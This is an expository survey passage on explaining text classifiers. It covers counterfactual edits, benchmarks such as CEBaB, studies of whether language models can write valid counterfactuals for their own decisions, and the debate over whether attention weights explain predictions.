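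Real classifiers are messier, but MiCE's edits and human edits to the same reviews also overlapped little, and both flipped the label. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend diversity, meaning several different edits of one text, because each can expose a different basis for the prediction. In the invented example, a user who collected all 210 edits would find each word of praise in 84 of them and could see that the ten words are interchangeable. Showing several edits makes the explanation longer. Showing only one leaves the choice to the generator or whoever runs it, so a lender explaining a refusal could pick the least embarrassing edit.

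The number of possible edits also makes it hard to judge the one a program returns. Suppose an edit changes 12% of the words. *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals* (2023) argues that we can't tell whether such a change is small without knowing the ideal edit, so these figures are useful only for comparing editors.

Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues, who wrote that paper, found a partial way round the problem, which is to give the editor its own output. Suppose it turns the positive text $x_0$ into the negative text $x_1$ by changing two words. Now it has to edit $x_1$ until the label is positive again. A two-word solution certainly exists, because undoing the first edit restores $x_0$. If the editor returns a text $x_2$ that differs from $x_1$ in three words, it has missed a smaller edit that is already known to work. With $d$ counting changed words, its shortfall is

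$$\max\left(0,\; d(x_1, x_2) - d(x_0, x_1)\right)$$

which is 1 here. Filandrianos and colleagues call their metric of this kind inconsistency, and they repeat the process over several rounds, which can also bring out patterns in the classifier that a single edit would hide.

The test works for any editor and needs no human-written answers, but it can only detect failures. An editor that needlessly changes four words every time has no shortfall, and neither does one that undoes its last edit. A good score is therefore weak evidence of minimality unless the average distance is also low.

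### One edit, several changes

Even a valid edit that is as small as possible can leave the cause unclear, because a few words can change several properties of a text at once. For example, in *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) put a short description of a patient, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with", in front of 150 medical exam questions and ran six language models on them. The six descriptions combined two sexes with three racial or ethnic groups. Compared with the same question without a description, the answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 cases, or about 20%.

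This may not be the effect of race and sex alone, because the added words also give an age, which is 45 unless the question already opens with one. The words can also be added to questions they don't fit, such as a case about a newborn baby or a question about statistics. Purkayastha and colleagues acknowledge this and call the procedure "a stress test rather than a clean causal intervention". Comparing a model's answers across descriptions would be cleaner, since "Black male" and "White male" can appear in the same sentence with the same age. That comparison still wouldn't show how a model answers when race is indicated only indirectly, through a name or a neighbourhood.

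Comparing groups of existing texts instead of editing them makes the problem worse, because the groups can differ in other ways too. Suppose a classifier gives restaurant reviews five stars if they praise the service and one star if they complain about it, and ignores what they say about the food. If opinions on food and service agree in 80% of reviews, reviews that praise the food average 4.2 stars and reviews that criticise it average 1.8. The difference is 2.4 stars, even though comments about the food have no effect on the rating. Measuring their effect requires pairs of reviews that differ only in what they say about the food.

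### Restaurant reviews that differ in one aspect

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to write such pairs by editing 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Each edit was meant to change one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) and leave the rest alone. In a simplified example from the paper, the original is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." To make the food negative, a worker writes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter." Another version leaves out the lobster, so the review expresses no view of the food. The result was 15,089 texts. Five people checked each edited aspect, and in 99% of cases a majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal. Five people also rated each text from one to five stars.

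For a pair of texts $x$ and $x'$ from the same original, which differ in one aspect, the effect on a classifier $f$ is simply

$$f(x') - f(x)$$

and the average over all such pairs estimates the effect of that aspect in general. The label doesn't have to flip. A change from five stars to four counts, and so does no change at all, whereas a search for valid edits would keep looking until something worked. The edits need not be small either. Their distances from the original cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, so changing one aspect cleanly often meant rewriting most of the review.

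The table gives the average change in stars for a BERT classifier, with the change in people's own ratings in brackets.

| | Complaint becomes praise | Complaint removed | Praise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.90 (+1.84) | +1.00 (+1.37) | −0.82 (−1.02) |
| Service | +1.42 (+0.98) | +0.89 (+0.91) | −0.45 (−0.53) |
| Ambiance | +1.27 (+0.93) | +0.79 (+0.91) | −0.50 (−0.50) |
| Noise | +0.75 (+0.72) | +0.44 (+0.48) | −0.23 (−0.47) |

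Abraham and colleagues consider BERT's effects well aligned with people's. The four aspects rank in the same order for both when a complaint becomes praise, but service and ambiance swap places when praise is removed. The last two columns also separate the effect of a complaint from the effect of praise, which a simple substitution combines. For every aspect, a complaint lowers the rating more than praise raises it, and for service it does so by about twice as much. So when a complaint about the waiter replaces praise, most of the drop in BERT's rating comes from adding the complaint rather than losing the praise. BERT matches people less closely on the overall effect of service, where changing a complaint to praise raises its rating by 1.42 stars and people's by only 0.98.

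Researchers can also use the pairs to test other explanation methods by comparing each method's estimated effect with the measured effect. Abraham and colleagues tested six, several of which look for a concept inside the network's vectors. None did better overall than a very simple baseline, which finds a real review by another diner with the desired combination of aspects, runs the classifier on both reviews and subtracts one output from the other. The comparison somewhat favored the baseline, because it used predicted labels for all four aspects and most of the other methods did not. Still, the result suggests that, for a classifier this simple to run, finding a roughly comparable text is more useful than extensive analysis of the network.

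*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), which also uses the CEBaB reviews, describes the pairs as approximate counterfactuals. The true counterfactual is the review that the same diner would have written if the lobster had been bad, and that diner might also have been less generous about the decor. A more practical limit of CEBaB is that someone has to name the aspects in advance. Edits to four aspects of a restaurant review could not have revealed that a classifier relies on "7/10" at the end of a film review, which MiCE found without anyone suspecting it beforehand.

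### Pairs written or found by a program

Writing thousands of pairs by hand is slow, so Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, had a language model write them. Their prompts name the aspect to change and the aspects to hold fixed. Deciding which to hold fixed requires a causal graph, a diagram of what the researchers believe influences what. If expensive restaurants tend to have both better food and better service, price is a confounder, a common cause of the two, and the rewrite should keep it the same. If bad food makes diners harsher about the service, service is a mediator, because food affects the review partly through it. Researchers can let service change or hold it fixed, depending on whether they want to measure the food's total effect or only its direct effect.

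In tests on CEBaB with five classifiers, two of them language models with billions of parameters, Gat and colleagues found that these rewrites gave strong estimates of the effects. The rewrites don't depend on the classifier, so one set can be used to compare several. Because generating them is slow, Gat and colleagues also propose a faster method that finds a suitable match among existing texts. It uses a language model to write counterfactuals only while training the matching program, which learns to place each text close to its counterfactuals and far from texts in which the wrong things have changed. To explain a prediction, the program looks up the nearest candidates, which is up to 1,000 times faster than generating rewrites. Averaging over several matches or rewrites improved every method they tried.

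They also prove a theorem about order-faithfulness, a minimum standard under which a method may rank one concept's effect above another's only if the first concept's true average effect is larger. According to the theorem, methods that use approximate counterfactuals meet this standard, and methods that use only observed data can fail it. To prove the second claim, they add a hidden common cause that reverses the true order of two effects without changing the distribution of observed texts. A method that uses only those texts gives the same ranking in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

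The first half holds only if the approximate counterfactual produces, on average, the same prediction as the true one. A language model breaks that condition if it makes the waiter rude but also makes the lobster worse, and the theorem provides no way to detect this. The causal graph can also be wrong. Gat and colleagues built a second benchmark, on people's stance towards topics such as abortion, that uses GPT-4's rewrites as the reference answers. It reproduced their main findings, but it gives weaker support than CEBaB because a language model's rewrites may contain the same mistakes as the reference answers.

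### Changing the vector instead of the words

Some texts have no sensible counterfactual. If a biography describes a woman's pregnancy, it is unclear what the same biography of a man should contain. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, keep the text unchanged and instead edit the vector that a network such as BERT computes from it.

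They need a collection of texts labelled with the attribute in question, say gender. The first step is to find the directions in which the vectors vary together with that label. With two values there is just one such direction, out of 768 in the smaller BERT. They split each vector $x$ into the part along it, $x^{\parallel}$, and the remainder, $x^{\perp}$, from which no linear formula can predict gender any better than a constant guess. The remainder stays as it is. For the other part, they take only the texts about men and fit a linear regression that predicts $x^{\parallel}$ from $x^{\perp}$. The male counterpart of a text about a woman is then

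$$x_{\text{male}} = x^{\perp} + \left(W_{\text{male}}\, x^{\perp} + b_{\text{male}}\right)$$

where $W_{\text{male}}$ and $b_{\text{male}}$ come from the regression and the bracket lies along the gender direction. The classifier's output layer runs on this new vector, and the change in its output is the estimated effect. No language model has to write anything, and the calculation is cheap. It also works for attributes with more than two values, so an auditor can see which particular group a classifier treats differently.

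This method depends on assumptions about how the network stores information. Lemberger and Saillenfest call linearity a strong assumption, since a network may also encode gender in ways that no linear formula picks up, and that information would remain in $x^{\perp}$. Their argument that the new vector is a genuine counterfactual also assumes that the vectors follow a bell-shaped distribution for each value of the attribute. Confounding can return too. If most of the nurses in the collection are women, the gender direction will partly reflect occupation, and moving a vector along it may make the text look less like one about a nurse.

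A reader could spot such a side effect in an edited sentence, but not in a vector of 768 numbers. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2025) addresses this by converting the altered vectors back into text, which shows the changes in wording that go with a given intervention.

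## Can a language model write reliable counterfactuals for its own decisions?

The edits described so far came from search programs, from people, or from generators that explain a different model. A language model that labels a text can also write the edit for its own label. After the model labels a review "positive", a user can ask how the review would have to change for the label to be "negative". This needs no gradients or search, so it works with any model that can be prompted. But the reply is only the model's prediction of its own behaviour, which can be wrong.

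### Checking the edit in a fresh context

One way to check a model's counterfactuals is to have it answer a question about a text, rewrite the text so that its answer would change to a specified one, and then answer the question again for the rewritten text. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, give an arithmetic problem as an example of how a model can fail this check. A man puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds brownies until the weight triples, adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans, and finally doubles the weight with gummy worms. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly answered 16. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3. It then answered the new problem with 26, which was neither the target nor the correct answer, 22.

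The edit fails as an explanation only because the model answered 26. If the model had wrongly answered 25, the edit would have been valid, because it would have correctly described the model's behaviour.

The last step has to take place in a new conversation. Otherwise the model's context, the text it receives as input, still contains its first answer and the request for 25, and the model can pass the test by repeating the number. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues ran the step both ways. On school maths problems, 6% of the edits by Google's Gemma 2 27B were valid in a fresh context, compared with 85% when the earlier messages were included. For Mistral Small (24 billion parameters), the figures were 0% and 86%. The earlier messages can also lower the score. On film-review sentences, a DeepSeek reasoning model, trained to write out its steps before it answers, fell from 92% in a fresh context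 to 54% with the earlier messages included. To predict how the model will treat the next text, a user needs the fresh-context figure, because that text will arrive without the old conversation.

The study covered seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and six sets of questions. In a fresh context, five of the seven models wrote valid edits for more than 90% of the film-review sentences, while none exceeded 13% on the maths problems. The valid edits to film reviews were large, though. Gemma 2 27B wrote valid edits for 99% of the sentences, with an average edit distance of 72% of the text's length.

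### Inputs few enough to test them all

For ordinary text, the smallest edit that would have changed the model's answer is usually unknown. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* by using tasks with a small set of possible inputs. In their income task, the model reads a short text stating a US resident's age and education, and answers whether the person earned more than $50,000 in 2018. The 80 ages and 24 levels of education give 1,920 possible people. A second task asks whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 houses). A third asks whether a patient has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 patients).

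Mayne and colleagues ran each model on every possible input, which gave them its complete decision boundary. They then asked the model to edit each input so that its answer would change, and looked up its recorded answer to the edited version. This test checks the edits only against the model's own answers, so it doesn't matter whether the model is right about American incomes.

They measured distance by taking the change in each feature as a share of that feature's full range, and averaging over the $p$ features:

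$$d(x, c) = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|x_k - c_k|}{\text{range}_k}$$

The excess distance of a valid edit $c$ is $d(x, c) - d(x, c^*)$, where $c^*$ is the nearest input that gets the other answer. In an invented example, a model predicts an income below $50,000 for a 30-year-old with a high-school diploma, and the nearest edit that flips its answer changes the age to 38. Ages span 79 years, so this edit has a distance of $(8/79 + 0)/2$, or about 0.05. If the model instead returns a 45-year-old with a bachelor's degree, five steps up the education scale, the distance is $(15/79 + 5/23)/2$, about 0.20, and the excess distance is 0.15. Mayne and colleagues also measured exact matches, the share of all inputs for which the model's edit was a nearest valid one.

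The study covered seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models (32 and 70 billion parameters), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model received two kinds of request. One was for a revision that would change the model's answer. The other was for the smallest such revision, and it included an explanation of the distance formula and an instruction that the result should "fall just the other side of your internal decision boundary". The table shows averages over the seven models.

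| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, any edit requested | 97.1% | 95.6% | 97.9% |
| Valid, smallest edit requested | 36.3% | 19.6% | 27.1% |
| Excess distance, any edit | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Excess distance, smallest edit | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Exact match, any edit | 8.5% | 0.04% | 0.09% |
| Exact match, smallest edit | 18.1% | 12.4% | 14.4% |

Across all models and tasks, the edit was an exact match in 2.9% of cases when the request set no limit and in 14.9% when the request was for the smallest change. No model exceeded 32% on any task.

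The high validity in the top row is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the models often made enormous changes. When o3 had to edit a house to bring its price above $1.5 million, it returned the largest house available in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. This edit flips the label, but the user learns only that bigger houses cost more. When asked for small edits, the models usually changed too little to flip the label. A clinician who received such an edit could wrongly conclude that slightly lower blood pressure would change a patient's predicted diagnosis.

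The low excess distance for small edits is also less impressive because Mayne and colleagues compute it only for valid edits. They point out that a tiny change can succeed when the original input is already next to the decision boundary, so a model that always made tiny changes would have a low excess distance on those inputs.

The pattern held in Llama 3.3 70B with three other distance measures and with 20 rewordings of each request. It also held in all seven models with more randomness in the answers.

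### What holds the models back

A model can't find a stable boundary if its answers change with every rewording of the question, so Mayne and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on 50 versions of the income question. Its answers were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its invalid edits stayed invalid under all 50 versions.

The next experiment tested whether models can compare distances. Each model had to pick which of four houses was closest to a given house, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The three reasoning models scored between 98% and 100%, and the others between 58% and 72%. Poor arithmetic may therefore hold back the weaker models, but it can't explain why o3, which scored 100% here, wrote valid small edits for only 40% of the houses.

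Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the larger DeepSeek model's reasoning traces on house prices and found no explicit attempt to predict what the model itself would answer. The model cited general facts, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price, and often referred to the boundary as belonging to some external model. Written reasoning may not reflect everything that determines an answer, so this evidence is only suggestive.

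In a further experiment, Mayne and colleagues told the model to propose at least five candidates, predict its own answer to each in a new conversation, and adjust them towards the boundary. The model followed the plan, but its predictions were often wrong. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, while excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033. They suggest this is unsurprising, because standard training never rewards a model for predicting its own answers in other conversations. They leave open whether training could teach a model to do this.

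None of the models could test a candidate edit and see the result, a step that had made a large difference in the iFlip experiments. In the income task, a program could find the nearest valid edit by running the model at most 1,920 times, so the failure is limited to what a model can say about its own decisions without testing them.

### Larger models flip their own labels more often

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They tested four Llama 3 models and six Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and pairs of sentences where the task is to decide whether one implies the other. Each model labelled the text, edited it and then labelled the edited version.

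Flip rates rose steeply with model size. Averaged over three prompt styles, the smallest Llama model flipped its own label for 4.2% of the reviews and the largest for 89.3%. On the sentence pairs, the smallest Qwen model flipped its label for 51.4% and the largest for 93.6%. The rank correlation between size and flip rate was 0.87. In a regression that controlled for task, model family and prompt, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points per doubling of size.

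That 12-point average includes a plateau. With the plainest prompt, Llama rose from 3.0% on film reviews at 1 billion parameters to 79.9% at 8 billion, or roughly 26 points per doubling. Going from 8 to 70 billion, slightly more than three further doublings, added only 2.5 points. The average is therefore a poor guide to results beyond 70 billion parameters, where the percentage has little room left to rise.

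The disagreement with Mayne and colleagues about model size is therefore smaller than it first appears. They found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance, but every model in their study with a published size had at least 27 billion parameters, and so was past the steepest part of the curve. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tend to produce valid edits more often, but in their results with the simpler prompt, the larger model had higher validity in 12 of 18 comparisons within a model family, lower validity in five, and equal validity in one.

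The findings on minimality appear to conflict because the two studies measure different things. Kalyvas and colleagues score closeness, which is one minus the normalised edit distance from the original. Mayne and colleagues measure how far an edit goes beyond the nearest one that works. The invented edit to the 30-year-old has a distance of 0.20, so its closeness would be a respectable 0.80, even though that distance is four times what was needed. Kalyvas and colleagues acknowledge that a high closeness score does not prove an edit is the smallest possible. Their largest Qwen model scored 0.78 on film reviews with the plainest prompt, but nobody knows whether changing one word would have been enough.

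Both studies asked for minimal edits, but Kalyvas and colleagues also told the model to change the words crucial for the classification. In their illustration, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Almost any competent classifier would change its label after this edit. A larger model could therefore achieve a high flip rate because it is better at writing and recognising positive reviews, without any special information about itself. Comparing how often a model's edits change its own label with how often they change other models' labels would help to settle this, but the study doesn't include that test.

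The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because large models can usually identify the direction in which to change a text but are bad at estimating how far to change it.

### Edits that look better

One of the three prompts in the study by Kalyvas and colleagues asked the model to list the words behind its label and then change only those words, and as few as possible. The researchers used texts in which people had marked the evidence for the correct label, and measured the share of each model's changes that fell inside the marked passages. This rationale-guided prompt gave the highest share in 15 of 20 combinations of task and model, and also the highest closeness in 15 of 20.

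This prompt did not make the edits more valid. For Qwen 72B on film reviews, the flip rate fell from 94.0% with the plain prompt to 82.9%, even as closeness rose from 0.78 to 0.89. The flip rate was lower than with the plain prompt in only nine of the 20 combinations, so Kalyvas and colleagues' claim that the prompt lowers it is too broad, although the nine include both tasks for all three of the largest Qwen models. The prompt did worse in 13 combinations than one that kept the original question and answer in view while the model wrote its edit.

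A prompt can increase an explanation's overlap with human evidence, which measures plausibility, without making the explanation more faithful. In the study by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, asking for the important words first also had mixed effects on validity. It raised validity from 0% to over 70% for Mistral Small on maths problems, but cut it from 90% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B on yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan.

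Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, had the model write a counterfactual edit before naming the important words. They then masked those words and had the model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment. For film-review sentences with two named words, GPT-4o's label flipped 77% of the time when it named the words directly and 82% when it wrote the edit first. The sample was only 100 sentences, so this five-sentence difference could easily be chance.

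### Medical questions and newer models

Flipping a sentiment label is easier than changing a diagnosis. Purkayastha and colleagues, whose demographic test appeared in the previous section, also asked their six models to make the smallest realistic change to a medical exam question that would make a different, specified answer correct. In one success, a model doubled the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms. This doubled the loading dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, from 1,500 to 3,000 units, which was the target answer. In one failure, a model changed a patient with an inflamed bowel from a man to a woman and then gave the same answer as before.

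Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) met all the conditions, which included being plausible, changing a limited amount of the case, and producing the right answer. More than half of the failures left the answer unchanged, and about a quarter changed too much of the case. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts. The smaller DeepSeek model succeeded in 10.0%, although it answered 81.6% of the original questions correctly and had written valid edits for 92% of film-review sentences. Automated judges, mostly GPT-4o mini, assessed plausibility, and no clinician checked their assessments, so the exact percentages are weak evidence.

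This study tests the newest models in any of these experiments, the open-weight MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-4.7 Flash. The closed models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7) all date from spring 2025 or earlier. Kalyvas and colleagues published in September 2026 but used models released in 2024. None of the studies tests a closed frontier model from 2026, so they cannot show whether the weakness Mayne and colleagues found persists in the most capable systems.

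### Training a model to explain itself

If models forecast their own behaviour badly because nothing in their training rewards it, training on correct forecasts might help. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried this with two open models, Tulu 2 7B and 13B. They had no true explanations to train on, so they built approximate ones using leave-one-out. They removed each word in turn and chose the one whose removal most lowered the probability of the label the model had predicted. The model learned to name that word, to return the text with it blanked out, or to replace it with a word that suits the second most likely label, as when "I hate waking up early" becomes "I love waking up early". A Tulu model supplied the replacements. Each training run combined 50,000 such examples with 10,000 from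 the model's original training data to preserve its other abilities.

The table shows how often one-word counterfactual edits flipped the model's label in a separate session, before and after training.

| | Tulu 2 7B | Tulu 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 17.3% → 24.1% | 30.3% → 59.5% |
| News topics | 8.7% → 24.9% | 4.9% → 41.7% |
| Sentence pairs | 7.6% → 17.0% | 24.3% → 19.2% |

Training the same models on correct labels instead of explanations gave no comparable gains, so extra practice at classification probably doesn't explain the improvement. Models trained to write counterfactual edits for one task struggled to write valid ones for another, whereas training to name important words transferred more reliably. Doi and colleagues did find some transfer between explanation formats. The 13B model wrote valid edits more often after learning only to name the important word in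 a tweet.

These percentages cover only replies that followed the format and changed exactly one word, and the set of such replies can differ before and after training. Because the edit length was fixed, the experiment also did not teach the models to judge how large an edit has to be, which the models in the income and house-price tasks could not do. Doi and colleagues did not test whether the trained models' explanations help people predict the models' answers.

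Training also changes the model that the explanations describe. Doi and colleagues identified the important words for each model before training it to write counterfactual edits. This training raised the 13B model's accuracy on tweets from 71.2% to 79.5%, so some of its decisions changed, and explanations that fitted the old model may not fit the new one. Repeating the leave-one-out step on the trained model would show how many of the important words had changed.

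## Do attention weights show why a classifier decided as it did?

By 2019, researchers routinely used attention weights to explain predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) reported experimental evidence against this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Both studies mainly used recurrent networks with a single attention layer, an older and simpler design than the transformer. Neither tested BERT, so their results don't automatically apply to it.

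### One weight for each word

A recurrent network reads a text word by word and updates a vector, the hidden state, at each word. The classifiers in the dispute use LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), recurrent networks with learned gates that control how much of the old state to keep. One LSTM reads the text from left to right and another from right to left, a pair known as a BiLSTM, and the network joins their two states at each position $t$ into a vector $h_t$. This vector can therefore contain information from the whole text, not just from word $t$.

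The attention layer then gives each $h_t$ a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_t$. The output layer receives only the weighted sum of the hidden states. A 20-word review therefore has 20 weights and, unlike with BERT, nobody has to choose among heads and layers.

With two labels, the output layer computes a single logit. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, rewrite it in a useful way:

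$$z = w \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t + b = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

The second step holds because the weights sum to one. The bracketed term is the logit the classifier would produce if position $t$ had all the weight. The output is therefore a weighted average of these position logits, and an attention map shows the weights but not the logits.

### Do the highest weights mark the most important words?

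Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. They compared the weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores on tasks that included film reviews, news, hospital discharge summaries and questions about short stories.

To compare two rankings they used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of words. If $C$ pairs have the same order in both rankings, $D$ pairs have opposite orders, and there are $n$ words and no ties,

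$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose attention ranks the words of our five-word review "superb", "moving", "film", "and", "A", and leave-one-out gives the same ranking except that "film" comes before "moving". Nine of the ten word pairs have the same order in both rankings, so $\tau$ is $(9 - 1)/10 = 0.8$. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

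The table shows the average $\tau$ between attention weights and the other measures. The middle column comes from a simpler network without an LSTM. It transforms each word's embedding separately, so no information passes between words before the attention layer.

| | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, simpler network | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
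| Newsgroup posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Hospital summaries, no diabetes | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Hospital summaries, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Story questions, two facts needed | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

Across the tasks, the gradient averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the BiLSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the simpler network. A value of 0.37 means that the two rankings agree on just over two thirds of the pairs, where chance would give half. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM has lower values because it mixes information from different words. It computes the weights from hidden states that any word in the text may have influenced, but the map displays each weight as if it belonged to one word.

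These correlations may understate the agreement. Most words in a long review hardly matter, so their ranking is close to arbitrary, which lowers $\tau$ even when both measures pick the same few important words. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that such noise should also weaken the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. On average, those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention. Jain and Wallace also concede that neither is a perfect measure of importance.

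Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, avoid the noise by looking only at the word whose masking most lowers the classifier's confidence. They check how highly that word ranks by attention weight. Their LSTM classified the attitude of one person or thing in a sentence towards another. On one of their two datasets, its attention did not focus on the words that its predictions depended on. Training the attention weights to match words that people had marked as evidence corrected this and made the classifier more accurate.

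### Removing weights until the label changes

A hidden state may matter to the output even if nobody can say which word it stands for. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, therefore asked only whether the weights show which hidden states matter to the rest of the network. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the output layer again.

Serrano and Smith's classifiers assigned topics or star ratings, with five or ten possible labels. Some had one attention layer over all the words. Others had two, one over the words of each sentence and one over the sentences, and for these they tested only the second layer. In the recurrent version of the two-layer design, they compared removing the sentence with the highest weight with removing another sentence chosen at random. In 7.6% to 12.2% of texts, depending on the dataset, removing the highest-weighted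 sentence changed the label and removing the random one did not. The reverse happened in a few per cent of texts at most. The highest weight was thus a better guide than chance, but in 84.2% to 89.6% of texts neither removal changed the label.

The top sentence may still have been important. A question about sport may mention the sport in several sentences, and any one of them could be enough to identify the topic. To allow for this, Serrano and Smith removed weights one after another, starting with the highest, until the label changed. If the order reflects importance, a few removals should be enough to change it. They compared this order with a random one and with one based on gradients, which starts with the weight whose increase would most raise the predicted label's probability.

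Removing weights in attention order usually changed the label sooner than removing them at random. But in every model with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In recurrent models with one attention layer over hundreds of words, a very large share of the weights often had to be removed before the label changed. Models with convolutional encoders, which here combined each word with only the two nearest words on each side, needed far fewer removals. Models with no encoder needed fewer still, and there the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's comparison of the BiLSTM and the simpler network.

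### Very different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace had a second expectation: if the weights explain the output, different weights should produce a different output. They tested this by changing the weights of a trained BiLSTM while keeping its hidden states fixed. To measure the change in output they used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

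$$\text{TVD}(p, p') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - p'_k|$$

If the probabilities of positive and negative move from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%, the distance is 0.1.

They first shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in output. For many texts it was small, even when one word had held a large share of the weight. Then they searched for the most different weights that would leave the output almost unchanged, within 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for answering questions. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each set with their average $m = (\alpha + \alpha')/2$:

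$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \alpha') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha_t \log\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha'_t \log\frac{\alpha'_t}{m_t}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when the sets are identical and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when no word has weight in both. If one set gives "superb" 90% and "film" 10%, and the other gives them the reverse, the divergence is about 0.37.

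Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while barely changing the classifier's output, and the difference they found was often close to the maximum. In one film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the classifier gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The probability was the same with weights that highlighted "was" instead. The clearest exception was hospital summaries that the classifier labelled as diabetes, where moving the weights changed the output considerably. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in those summaries are reliable signs of the diagnosis, so the output falls when the weights shift away from them.

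Tutek and Šnajder's formula shows how attention weights can have little effect on the output. If every position logit lies between 2.9 and 3.1, so does the output logit, whatever the weights are. When they computed the probability that each position would give on its own in an example sentence, most positions gave nearly the same probability as the whole text. The BiLSTM had spread the evidence for the label across the sentence, so even a neutral word's hidden state was enough to predict that label.

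How far this happens depends on the task. For business and world news, positions gave the right label an average probability of 0.89, and shuffling the weights lowered the classifier's F1 score by only 3.9 points. (F1 combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of positive cases found, here on a scale of 0 to 100.) For film reviews, the average probability was 0.63 and F1 fell by 13.4 points. For summaries about two kinds of anaemia, the average probability was 0.57 and F1 fell by 22.4 points. So the weights do influence predictions on some tasks.

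Tutek and Šnajder then trained BiLSTMs with a penalty on the distance between each hidden state and the embedding of its own word. Shuffling the attention weights now lowered F1 by 43.3 points on film reviews, while the penalty itself lowered F1 without shuffling only from 88.3 to 87.1. They interpret this greater sensitivity as a sign that the weights are more faithful, although they call the method far from foolproof. Their interpretation seems reasonable, since the penalty limits how much a hidden state can represent other words, but sensitivity alone shows only that the weights affect the output.

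Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, tried a different remedy. They multiply each weighted hidden state by a learned score that depends on the word but not on its context. Across five kinds of encoder, including BERT with an extra attention layer on top, they removed the top-ranked word from each text and measured the share of texts whose label changed. For one common form of attention, the simplest version of the score improved results on this test when words were ranked by attention weight times its gradient, raising the share from 11.7% to 14.0%. It made results slightly worse when words were ranked by weight alone, as in an attention map, lowering the share from 8.4% to 7.3%.

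### Could a trained network produce the other weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter find the correlation experiments convincing but criticize the alternative weights. In a working network, the attention layer computes the weights from the hidden states, and training adjusts both together. Jain and Wallace removed this link and chose new weights for each text separately. For an average film review in their data, which has 179 words, a search can adjust 179 weights to keep a single output fixed, so its success does not surprise Wiegreffe and Pinter. They argue that Jain and Wallace needed to show a trained network that would compute such weights by itself.

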